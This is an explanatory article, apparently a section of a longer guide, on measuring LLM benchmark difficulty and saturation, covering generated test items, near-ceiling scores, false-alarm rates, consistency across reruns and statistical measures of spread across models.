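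The idea that generators write typical cases is mostly conjecture, though it is plausible because language models learn to produce likely text and hard items are often unusual. Gill and colleagues similarly wonder whether their generated questions lacked the creativity of human ones. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) offers some support. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 beat humans at solving most kinds of these puzzles, in which contestants work out the rules of a language from a few examples, but the models couldn't write puzzles of olympiad standard. One of o1's valid puzzles asked for Spanish translations of sentences such as "The girl is tall", and the examples made the answers easy to deduce. The models also seemed to write similar puzzles for every language, whereas the best puzzles depend on features peculiar to one language. Still, no experiment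 has made items less typical while holding everything else fixed.

A related conjecture is that generated items are easy because models share the knowledge needed to answer them. To plant a false claim and record it correctly, the generator must have learned the truth. In the kettle review, the truth was that water doesn't boil at 70 °C at sea level, which every other model has also learned, since they were all trained on much the same text. Models also judge difficulty similarly. In the study by Li and colleagues, their difficulty ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. If sharing a generator's knowledge makes its items easier, the generator should benefit most. But when Gill and colleagues rebuilt two reading tests with questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o gained more from the change than GPT-4 Turbo did on both tests. This is evidence against a special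 advantage for the generator, but not against an advantage that all models share.

Researchers have measured the effect of planting flaws but have not established its cause. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could point to the wrong words in long image captions. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and reward finding the wrong words without marking correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. This large gap could come from telltale wording, from the kind of error, or partly from the number of errors in each set, since such scores tend to fall when errors are rare. Models that did better on planted errors also tended to do better on natural ones, so the planted set could still help to rank them.

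*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) shows more clearly why one crude kind of flaw is easy to detect. It tested detectors that measure how close in meaning an answer is to its source text. When the false answers were answers to other questions, they were so far off topic that the detectors separated them perfectly, with a false-alarm rate of 0 percent. On HaluEval, a set of false answers from ChatGPT, the rate was 100 percent. The paper presents this as a difference between synthetic and real hallucinations. But Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic too, because its makers generated and filtered the false answers. On that reading, the result shows that this type of detector easily catches swapped answers but can fail to distinguish flawed answers written by a model from correct ones.

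Validity checks can't explain why a plain request yields easy items, because direct prompting has no checks, but they may matter in more careful procedures. If a checker keeps only questions whose answers it can confirm, it will discard questions that are too hard for it along with the faulty ones. Gill and colleagues had a similar worry about their own filters. A model's attempts at hard questions may also be faulty more often. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gave models an answer and asked for a matching question. For the answer 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. In a small sample, the faulty questions about numbers often needed several steps, while the valid ones were often as simple as asking for 19 squared, so even a perfect filter would have left mostly easy questions. The share of questions that checks discard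 varies, however, and in *Ask-E* a consistency check discarded under 1 percent.

### Can a model write what it cannot solve?

There is also a reason to expect hard items. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argued that models can be better at producing expert-like text than at understanding it, because they train directly on such text. The paper compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the right one from a list. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. For example, it wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then said that they had sketched only one.

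When GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a news article, it was right 100 percent of the time if the wrong summaries were off topic, and 19 percent of the time if they were subtly wrong. Today's models would do far better, but the drop is another sign that the difficulty of detecting an error depends heavily on the kind of error.

The paradox is that a person who wrote as well as a model would understand more than the model does. It doesn't follow that a model will fail to answer its own questions. Balepur and colleagues compared writing and answering in 16 models from 2024 and found that the result depended on the subject. The models were much better at answering questions about numbers than at writing valid ones, but slightly better at writing when the subject was names or other facts in words. Models could sometimes answer even their faulty questions, as when GPT-4 correctly gave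 77 as the sum of the first eight primes.

A model can write items it would struggle to solve if it can get the answers another way. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) describes kinds of question that GPT-4 could pose but struggled to answer, such as how many words in a sentence have an odd number of letters, which a few lines of code can count. In a detection task, a generator can change one figure in a long financial report and record the change, while the model being tested has to find it among hundreds of others. The generator might well fail to find that figure if given only the altered report. But this makes a hard item only if the generator picks a flaw that is hard to find, and a plain request leaves that choice to its own estimate of difficulty.

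## What can a near-ceiling score hide?

When a generator plants flaws that are far too easy to find, models of quite different ability end up with almost the same score. A simple formula shows how strong this effect is. Give each model a number for its ability, a, and each item a number for its difficulty, d. The model's chance of getting the item right is

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where e is about 2.718. This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, and it is the starting point of item response theory, the branch of educational testing that studies individual items. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. Around that point the curve is steep, so a small advantage in ability raises the score a lot. Near 100 percent the curve is almost flat.

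### How easy items squeeze scores together

Suppose the shop compares two models with abilities 2 and 3. One set of reviews contains crude false claims with a difficulty of −2, like the one about the kettle. Another contains subtle false claims with a difficulty of 2.5.

| | Crude claims (difficulty −2) | Subtle claims (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (ability 2) | 98.2% | 37.8% |
| Stronger model (ability 3) | 99.3% | 62.2% |
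| Gap | 1.1 points | 24.5 points |
| Items needed to detect the gap | about 1,500 | about 62 |

The models are the same in both columns, but the gap between them is 22 times smaller on the crude claims.

The last row depends on noise as well as the gap. A model's score varies by luck from one set of items to the next. If its chance of success on an item is p, the standard deviation of its result on that item is √(p(1 − p)). This is largest when p is 50 percent and zero when p is 100 percent, because a model that never fails always gets the same score. Scores near the ceiling are therefore less noisy, which could partly offset the smaller gap.

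Near the ceiling, the noise shrinks more slowly than the gap between the two models' scores. Making every item easier by one unit divides both models' miss rates by about 2.7. The gap between the scores equals the gap between the miss rates, so it shrinks by the same factor. The noise depends on the square root of the miss rate, so it shrinks by a factor of only about 1.6. Between the two columns of the table, the gap shrinks 22-fold and the noise 4.4-fold.

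The number of items that each model must answer is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of success. The constant 7.85 reflects two conventional standards. The test should have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (its power), and only a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference between equally good models. For the crude claims, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0243 / 0.0113², or about 1,500 items. For the subtle ones it gives 7.85 × 0.470 / 0.245², or about 62. These figures are for an unpaired test, which treats the models as if they had answered separate items. Models on a panel usually answer the same items, and a test that makes use of this can need fewer.

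With only 200 crude claims, the weaker model would miss 3.6 on average and the stronger one 1.3. In about one run in five, the weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one. With 200 subtle claims, this would almost never happen.

The formula leaves out lucky guesses and assumes that every item in a set is equally difficult, though real sets usually contain a mixture. It also implies that scores will be close together near zero when items are far too hard.

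### The ratio of misses

In the example, the weaker model misses 1.8 percent of the crude claims, 2.7 times the stronger model's 0.67 percent. If the shop received 100,000 reviews with such claims, the weaker model would miss about 1,800 and the stronger one about 670. Scores of 98.2 and 99.3 make this difference easy to overlook. The ratio is larger than on the subtle claims, where the weaker model misses only 1.6 times as many as the stronger one.

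In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) counted errors instead of reporting percentages. They took questions from 15 older benchmarks, many of them considered saturated, and removed or corrected the faulty ones. Then they tested 24 models available in January 2025. On 274 cleaned questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made one error (a score of 99.6 percent) and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made seven (97.4 percent).

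It is easy to read too much into such a ratio. If two models are equally good and make eight errors between them, a split at least as uneven as seven to one happens about 7 percent of the time. Comparing errors instead of accuracy percentages makes a difference easier to see, but it doesn't add evidence. An engineer still needs enough items for both models to miss some.

Faulty questions also distort the ratio between models' error counts. In the original sample of 300 GSM8K questions, Vendrow and colleagues found 26 that were unusable and one with a wrong answer in the key. Cleaning the sample cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors came from faulty questions. If five faulty questions counted against both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1's errors would rise from one to six and GPT-4o's from seven to twelve, making a sevenfold difference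 look twofold.

The remaining errors may also have something in common. While reading the errors, the researchers noticed that some models had trouble saying which of two events happened second. They generated more questions of this kind, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small each failed more than 85 percent of them, nearly always by naming the first event. This weakness would barely lower the score on a benchmark with only a few such questions. Similarly, a model that catches 98 percent of false claims in reviews might miss almost every false claim about battery life, which would matter a lot to a shop that sells phones.

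### False alarms

A near-ceiling detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, as Zhang and Beheshti (2026) show in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They tested 15 openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each note with a planted error, such as the wrong bacterium named as the cause of an infection, was paired with a correct note that differed by one sentence. The researchers gave the models one note at a time, asked whether it contained an error, and counted how often each model was right about both notes in a pair.

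Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, flagged 94.2 percent of the flawed notes but also 92.8 percent of the sound ones. It classified both notes correctly in only 4.6 percent of pairs. The best model, Qwen 3-32B, did so in 28.0 percent. Tossing a fair coin for each note would get both right 25 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

That comparison makes the models look worse than they are. A model that can't tell two notes apart tends to give both the same verdict, which earns no credit, whereas coin flips often give different verdicts. So a model can score below 25 percent and still have some ability to tell flawed notes from sound ones. Llama 3.1-70B was right about both notes in only 20.0 percent of pairs, yet it flagged 63.6 percent of flawed notes and 48.6 percent of sound ones, a 15-point difference that is small but better than chance. Gemma 3-4B's difference was only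 1.4 points.

F1, a common summary score, has the same problem. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are flawed. If half of the notes are flawed, a model that flags everything has a detection rate of 1 and a precision of 1/2. Its F1 score is 2 × (1 × 1/2) / (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, although it never gets both notes in a pair right. On one of the English sets, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right, between 4.5 and 5.9 percent. The researchers also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on this set. Its F1 score was similar to theirs, at 0.66, but it got 42.3 percent of the pairs right.

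How often the models flagged notes also varied with language and wording. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36 percent of the notes in the Chinese set and 69 percent in the Japanese one, partly because the Japanese set contained a larger share of flawed notes. When a prompt told models to answer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous, seven of the 15 went from flagging most notes to flagging fewer than 40 percent on at least one set. A prompt can therefore raise or lower a model's detection rate without changing its ability to recognise errors.

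Most of these models scored far below the ceiling once false alarms counted against them. Zhang and Beheshti point out that the problem largely disappears when a model does well on both flawed and sound notes. If a model catches 98 percent of the flawed notes and clears 98 percent of the sound ones, it must be right about both notes in at least 96 percent of pairs.

### Consistency

A model that gets an item right once may get it wrong the next time, or fail on a slightly different version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, some text-only and some about a picture. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

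In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86 percent of families on average. They scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer these questions but didn't always do so.

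The drop is partly due to 16 correct answers in a row being harder to get than one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best single-try score, 97.8 percent. If its errors had fallen at random across all the questions, it would have passed about 70 percent of families (0.978 to the 16th power). It passed 92.4 percent, so its errors must have clustered in a small number of families.

A single-try average can't show whether a model has a few weak spots or slips occasionally on everything. A shop that knows its model is bad at checking battery claims can send those reviews to a person, but it can't do the same for random slips. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that random slips also add up when a task has many steps. If a model has an independent 96 percent chance of getting each step right, it will fail a 17-step task about half the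 time.

The stricter scoring also spread the models out. The top five were within about 2 points of each other on single tries but ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent on families. With 136 families, the standard error of the difference between the best and the fifth is about 4 points, so that difference is probably real, though differences between neighbouring models may not be. An engineer with a saturated test set could try this by running every review several times and moving each false claim into a few differently worded reviews.

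The 86 percent figure doesn't describe how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were deliberately looking for weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in reading a picture accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' scores, but gives no figure for how consistently people answer.

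### When the ceiling is good news

Near-ceiling scores on a valid benchmark can mean that the task is "solved", as Akhtar and colleagues put it. Reading the answers marked wrong is a good way to start checking this.

SingleEq, one of the benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, consists of very simple mathematics problems. Nine of the 109 original questions were faulty, and these accounted for 93 percent of the models' errors. On the remaining 100 questions, 22 of the 24 models made no errors, so models had practically solved the task.

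The other benchmark, Winograd WSC, tests whether a model understands what a pronoun refers to. In one question, stirring coffee with a pen turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. The best model scored 98.5 percent, but faulty questions caused only 10 percent of all errors. Every model made at least three genuine errors, so none had fully solved the task, although newer models may do better.

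A model that makes no errors on 100 items could still have a true error rate as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 items without an error. A 3 percent error rate may be fine for a shop's reviews but unacceptable for medical notes.

A model may also have seen the questions in training, and new questions of the same kind can reveal this. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems that matched GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised the questions. But many of the leading models did about as well on both sets,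 so memorisation doesn't explain their high scores.

New items from the same generator can't show whether the generator's flaws resemble real ones. On SoundnessBench, more proposals with swapped datasets would not have revealed how many natural flaws GPT-5.4 missed. The most useful check for the shop would be to test a model on real reviews in which people have found false claims, along with sound reviews of the same products. If the model still catches nearly all the false claims, raises few false alarms and gives the same verdicts when the engineer reruns the test, the shop can reasonably treat the task as solved for reviews of that kind.

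## How can spread across models be turned into a number?

Suppose the shop's engineer tests the same five models on two sets of reviews, A and B, each a mix of flawed and sound ones. The table shows the percentage of reviews in each set that each model judged correctly.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Set B | 91 | 84 | 73 | 62 | 40 |

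It's easy to see that B separates the models better when there are only two sets, but the engineer needs a number to compare 40 sets, or 40 versions of the prompt that produced them.

### Four simple measures

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. It is 3 points for set A and 51 for set B.

The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each score and the mean. Set A has a mean of 97.6 and an average squared distance of 1.04, so its standard deviation is 1.0. Set B has a mean of 70 and an average squared distance of 322, so its standard deviation is 17.9. Some software divides the sum of the squared distances by four instead of five, to correct for the small sample, and would report 1.1 and 20.1.

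The mean pairwise difference is easier to interpret because it is the average gap between two models' scores, taken over all ten pairs of the five models. It is 1.4 points for set A and 24.8 for set B. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) call this measure the "discriminability index" and compute it from scores between 0 and 1. As practical guidelines, they call a test strongly saturated if its index is below 0.05 and strongly discriminating if it is 0.20 or more. Set A's index is 0.014 and set B's is 0.248.

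The fourth measure is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a set minimum. With a minimum of 2 points, only one of the ten pairs in set A qualifies (the models that scored 99 and 96), while all ten qualify in set B. The result can depend heavily on the cutoff. Three other pairs in set A are exactly 2 points apart, so counting them too would raise its share from one in ten to four in ten. The share also stops rising once every pair qualifies, so five models scoring 95, 92, 89, 86 and 83 would match set B's 100% with a range of only 12 points.

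| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 3 | 51 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 17.9 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 1.4 | 24.8 |
| Pairs more than 2 points apart | 1 in 10 | 10 in 10 |

All four measures agree about these two sets, but they can disagree about others. The range depends on only the highest and lowest scores. If the scores on set B were 91, 65, 65, 65 and 40, the range would still be 51, even though three of the five models would be tied. The standard deviation would fall only to 16.1 and the mean pairwise difference to 20.4. The share of pairs would show the tie most clearly, dropping to seven in ten.

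The choice among the range, the standard deviation and the mean pairwise difference may not matter much in practice. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared about 20 measures of spread to see which best predicted whether a benchmark would rank small models in the same order as larger ones trained on the same texts. The models came from an earlier project, which had trained models of several sizes on 25 different collections of text. For each measure, the researchers divided a benchmark's spread by its noise, meaning how much a model's score fluctuated near the end of training. With any of the three measures, this ratio explained about 46 percent of the variation between benchmarks in how well the small and large models' rankings agreed. When the researchers also divided the spread by the mean score, the figures were 55 to 57 percent.

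The models in each comparison were the same size and differed only in their training text, so one very weak model was unlikely to stretch the range. The range might work less well on a more varied set of models. Spread was a poor predictor when it wasn't divided by noise.

### Combined scores

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, combine two of these measures in a discriminability score:

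(standard deviation / mean) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

For set A this is (1.02 / 97.6) × √0.1, or 0.003. For set B it is (17.9 / 70) × √1, or 0.256. Qian and colleagues found that benchmarks above 0.4 separate models well and those below 0.2 barely do. Set A is far below 0.2, and set B falls between the two thresholds despite its 51-point range.

They describe the share of pairs as a measure of significant differences, but they use the same 2-point cutoff regardless of how many questions a test has. One of their benchmarks, the mathematics competition AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer is worth 3.3 points and every pair of models that isn't tied counts as different.

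In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rate 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index combines three parts with nearly equal weights: discrimination, the room left above current scores (with a small adjustment for how fast scores are rising), and adoption. Adoption is the number of models with a reported score on the benchmark, with stronger models counting for more.

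The discrimination part combines two measures of spread. One is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which leaves out the most extreme scores. With the usual interpolation, this gap is 2.2 points for set A and 39.4 for set B. The other is a share of model pairs, with a cutoff of 2 percent of the benchmark's range instead of 2 points.

This relative cutoff defeats the purpose of having one, because it shrinks as the scores bunch together. Set A has a range of 3 points, so its cutoff is 0.06 points. Every pair except the two models tied at 98 then counts as different, and set A gets 90 percent, close to set B's 100 percent.

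The published ratings have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues list HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as saturated, yet it gets a perfect score for the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 percent of the range. Only four models had reported scores on it, so that share is based on six pairs. HumanEval ends up with a higher discrimination score than MMLU-Pro (0.55 against 0.46), although its percentile gap is smaller (12.4 points against 14.4). HumanEval ranks lower in the overall index (113th against 57th) because far more models report MMLU-Pro. The two have almost the same score for remaining room.

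Zhu and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.5 to 5 percent of the range and found that the overall ranking hardly changed. But all of these cutoffs shrink with the range, so the check doesn't address the problem. The discrimination score still has some use, because the percentile gap picks up bunching. It averages 0.39 across the seven benchmarks they list as saturated and 0.83 across five they list as still in active use at the frontier.

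### Thresholds

*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the strongest and weakest models on small groups of questions. GPT-4o mini wrote scenarios in which someone fails to follow a recommended practice in teaching, dietetics or caring for stroke patients. The model being tested is given a list of practices and chooses the one the person broke. Each scenario is asked about in four ways, from recalling a practice to comparing it with others, based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals.

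For each practice, the researchers estimated how often each of eight models answered correctly and subtracted the lowest rate from the highest. They treat a gap of about 0.2 as meaningful and one above 0.5 as unusually strong, partly by analogy with school grades, where a student who scores 50 out of 100 is clearly different from one who scores 100. The median gap was 0.714 for teaching practices and 0.509 for dietary ones. By these thresholds, set A's gap of 0.03 would be negligible and set B's gap of 0.51 would just count as unusually strong.

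The strongest and weakest models can change from one practice to the next, and picking them afresh each time makes the gaps larger. A median gap of 0.714 therefore doesn't mean that any two models differ by 71 points overall. On the teaching questions as a whole, the best and worst models were 52.6 points apart.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) counts high scores instead of measuring spread. It calls a test saturated if more than half of the models score above 80 percent. The study tested 41 small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on working out what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. On SNIPS, an older test with only seven possible answers, 32 of the 41 scored above 80 percent. SNIPS is clearly easy, since even BLOOM-7B, which averaged only about 21 percent across the study's groups of tests, scored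 91.4 percent on it.

Under this rule, set A is saturated because all five models score above 80, and set B is not because only two do. But the rule detects high scores, not a lack of spread. A set with scores of 99, 95, 90, 85 and 81 would count as saturated despite an 18-point range, while one on which every model scored 79 would not. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use a similar rule with a higher threshold. They consider a test unable to discriminate between models when most score above 90 percent. They also define a milder condition, ceiling saturation, in which two or three top models score above 95. A test with ceiling saturation can still separate the other models.

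### Hits or misses

A score of 98 percent and an error rate of 2 percent describe the same result, so a measure of spread shouldn't depend on which one is used. The four simple measures give the same value for both. For example, the error rates on set A are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 percent, which have the same range (3) and standard deviation (1.0) as the scores.

The discriminability score of Qian and colleagues depends on whether the same results are expressed as scores or error rates, because it divides by the mean. Set A has a mean score of 97.6 and a mean error rate of 2.4, so switching to errors multiplies its discriminability by about 40, from 0.003 to 0.134. Set B rises from 0.256 to 0.598, which moves it from the middle group into the one that separates models well.

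For the same reason, the formula tends to give hard tests higher scores than easy ones. If five models scored 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 percent on a very hard set, that set would also get 0.134, although the models would be just as close together as on set A. Qian and colleagues' results show this tendency across 11 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 15 benchmarks, including these four.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Range | Discriminability score |
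|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 37 and 85 | 48 | 0.17 |
| ARC | 56 and 95 | 39 | 0.11 |
| SuperGPQA | 9 and 40 | 31 | 0.34 |
| IFBench | 11 and 32 | 21 | 0.31 |

CommonsenseQA and ARC barely separate models by these thresholds, yet they have the widest ranges of the four benchmarks. IFBench has about half of ARC's range but nearly three times its separation score. Some of this mismatch could come from how the other nine models were distributed between the extremes, but most of it probably comes from the models' low scores on IFBench and SuperGPQA.

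The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, has the same weakness. It is roughly half the mean pairwise difference divided by the mean score. *Cetvel* (2025), a benchmark for Turkish, uses it to rank types of task by how well they separate models. Grammar correction and translation ranked near the top, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another ranked last, at 0.039. By the same formula, set A gets 0.006 if the engineer counts correct answers and 0.233 if they count errors. Ranking tasks this way therefore favors those on which models score low.

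Dividing the spread by the mean score makes tests with different units comparable. It also gives a gap between 10 and 20 percent more weight than one between 80 and 90, which is arguably right because the first is a bigger step. Near the ceiling, though, by the same reasoning, it makes more sense to divide by the mean error rate, since the worst model on set A makes four times as many errors as the best. If every test reports a percentage, the engineer can use the standard deviation or the mean pairwise difference without dividing.

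Heineman and colleagues got better predictions after dividing spread by the mean. But they also divided noise by the mean, so the means should largely have cancelled out when they divided spread by noise. Their result is evidence for comparing spread with noise, but not for using a score like that of Qian and colleagues on its own.

### Dependence on the panel

Spread depends on both the test and the panel. Suppose the engineer adds a very weak sixth model that scores 40 percent on set A.

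| | Set A | Set A with the weak model | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 3 | 59 | 51 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 1.4 | 20.1 | 24.8 |
| Pairs more than 2 points apart | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Discriminability score | 0.003 | 0.154 | 0.256 |
| Models above 80% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 |

Set A now has a wider range and a larger standard deviation than set B. Its mean pairwise difference has risen from 1.4 to 20.1, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou would class as strong discrimination. But the set is no better at ranking the original five models. It shows only that the sixth is much worse, which the shop probably already knew.

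The share of pairs and the discriminability score also rise, but they stay well below set B's figures. Counting the models above 80 percent works best here, because five out of six is still a large majority. A percentile gap protects against an outlier only if the panel is large enough. With six models, the 10th percentile still falls between the weak model and the next one, so the gap on set A rises from 2.2 points to 30.5.

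Something similar happened in the study by Chen and colleagues, where six of the eight models averaged between 67.0 and 73.2 percent on the teaching questions. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 36.3 percent, and Mixtral 8x7B averaged 20.6 percent, which is about what random guessing would give with five options. The table shows the range in each subject with and without these two models.

| Subject | Range, all eight models | Range without Llama and Mixtral |
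|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 52.6 | 6.2 |
| Dietetics | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| Caregiving | 9.0 | 6.0 |

With all eight models, the teaching questions seem to separate models more than four times as well as the dietary ones. Without the two outliers, the teaching scores have a smaller range than the dietary scores and about the same range as the caregiving scores. The mean pairwise difference for teaching falls from 0.20, which is strong on Arkoudas and Batzoglou's scale, to 0.03, which they would call strongly saturated. That label would be misleading here, because scores around 70 percent may leave plenty of room for improvement.

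An outlier's low score may come from the experiment's setup rather than a weak model. On MASSIVE, another test that Ganesh and colleagues used, scores ranged from 0 to 71.8 percent, a spread of 71.8 points. The model that scored 0 was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers had limited every model's response to 20 tokens, or fragments of words, and this one reached the limit before it gave an answer. Much of the range therefore came from the token limit. An engineer who finds a very wide range should read the lowest-scoring model's responses before concluding that the test separates models well.

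The index for a large panel can hide bunching among the top models, even when there are no outliers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models check 300 short logical proofs and find the first mistake in the faulty ones. Scores ran fairly evenly from 23 to 94 percent, and the discriminability index was 0.27. But the five best models scored between 90 and 94 percent, and the index among those five was only 0.018. The test sorts the whole panel well but separates the best models poorly, as the researchers note, so a buyer considering only the top five would learn little from the overall index.

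The same benchmark can also separate weak models well and strong ones badly. Heineman and colleagues compared models trained with similar amounts of computing power, at four levels of computing power. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, the range divided by the mean fell from 0.180 at the lowest level to 0.028 at the highest. On a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, it fell only from 0.491 to 0.383. HellaSwag had become too easy for the stronger models, while the mathematics problems still separated them. A published figure for spread therefore goes out of date as models improve, even if the test stays the same.

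### A fixed panel and a separate figure for the top

The obvious remedy is to compare tests only on the same models, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou recommend, though they accept that it isn't always possible. The Benchmark Health Index can't do this because it relies on the scores developers chose to publish. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions that ranks first in the index, has scores from 56 models, while HumanEval has scores from four. Zhu and colleagues found that removing models at random changed the rankings only gradually. But developers don't choose at random which scores to report, so that check can't rule out bias.

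For the shop, a fixed panel means running the same models on every candidate set, even as the engineer revises the prompt. When a new model comes out, the engineer should test it on the old sets as well as the new ones before comparing their spread. The panel should also resemble the models the shop is choosing among. If those are five strong models, a high figure from a panel of much weaker ones doesn't show that the set separates the five.

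Even with a fixed panel, a weak model could inflate the figures for every set. The engineer may still want to include one to check that a model can fail the test at all, and can report a separate figure for the strongest models. Among the top three, the range is 1 point on set A and 18 on set B, and adding the weak model to set A doesn't change its top-three range.

*PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for compact models that process images and text, measures spread by the range of its overall score. Across 42 models, that range is about twice the average range of 15 older benchmarks. A few very weak models could have caused the difference, so the researchers repeated the comparison with only the top five commercial models. The range was still more than twice as wide. The researchers nevertheless treat range as a secondary measure and rely mainly on how many pairs of models the benchmark can separate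 statistically.

The engineer should decide which models count as the strongest without using their scores on the set being examined. The shop could use their results on its other sets or on published benchmarks instead. The three highest scorers on a set owe their places partly to luck, so picking them by score tends to make them look closer together than they are. Zhu and colleagues avoid a similar circularity in the other parts of their index by estimating each model's strength from every benchmark except the one they are rating.

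A measure of spread can't show whether the differences between models are larger than chance would produce, even with a fixed panel and a separate figure for the top models. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) therefore reports both the standard deviation of six models' scores (0.283) and the average uncertainty in a single model's score (0.017).

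## How can real differences be told from noise?

Suppose that sets A and B, the engineer's two sets of reviews, contain 400 reviews each. Another 400 from the same generator would give every model a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n items, it is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

A model that scores 98 percent on 400 reviews has a standard error of 0.7 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 96.6 to 99.4 percent. If the engineer repeated the test with many new sets of 400 reviews, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar reviews.

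The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On set A, the best model scored 99 and the worst 96, with standard errors of 0.50 and 0.98 points. These combine to 1.10, so the 3-point gap is 2.73 standard errors. By convention, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant, because two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. The gap between the models at 98 and 96 is 1.66 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it.

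### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use the same ingredients to put a number on saturation. They take the five highest scores on a benchmark and divide the gap between the first and the fifth by the standard error of that gap. The result is the normalised range, R. In the standard-error formula, however, they replace the number of items with an effective size of n to the power 0.5, which is the square root of n. The saturation index is then

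exp(−R²)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything smaller as very low.

For set A, the effective size is √400, or 20. The standard error of the gap is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 20 + 0.96 × 0.04 / 20), or 0.049. R is 0.03 / 0.049, or 0.61, and the index is 0.69, just short of high saturation. For set B, R is 4.0 and the index is practically zero. The table shows the results for set A with other exponents.

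| Exponent | Effective size | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.69 | Moderate |
| 1 | 400 | 2.73 | below 0.001 | Very low |

The same five scores can therefore land in the top, middle or bottom category, depending on an exponent the researchers chose.

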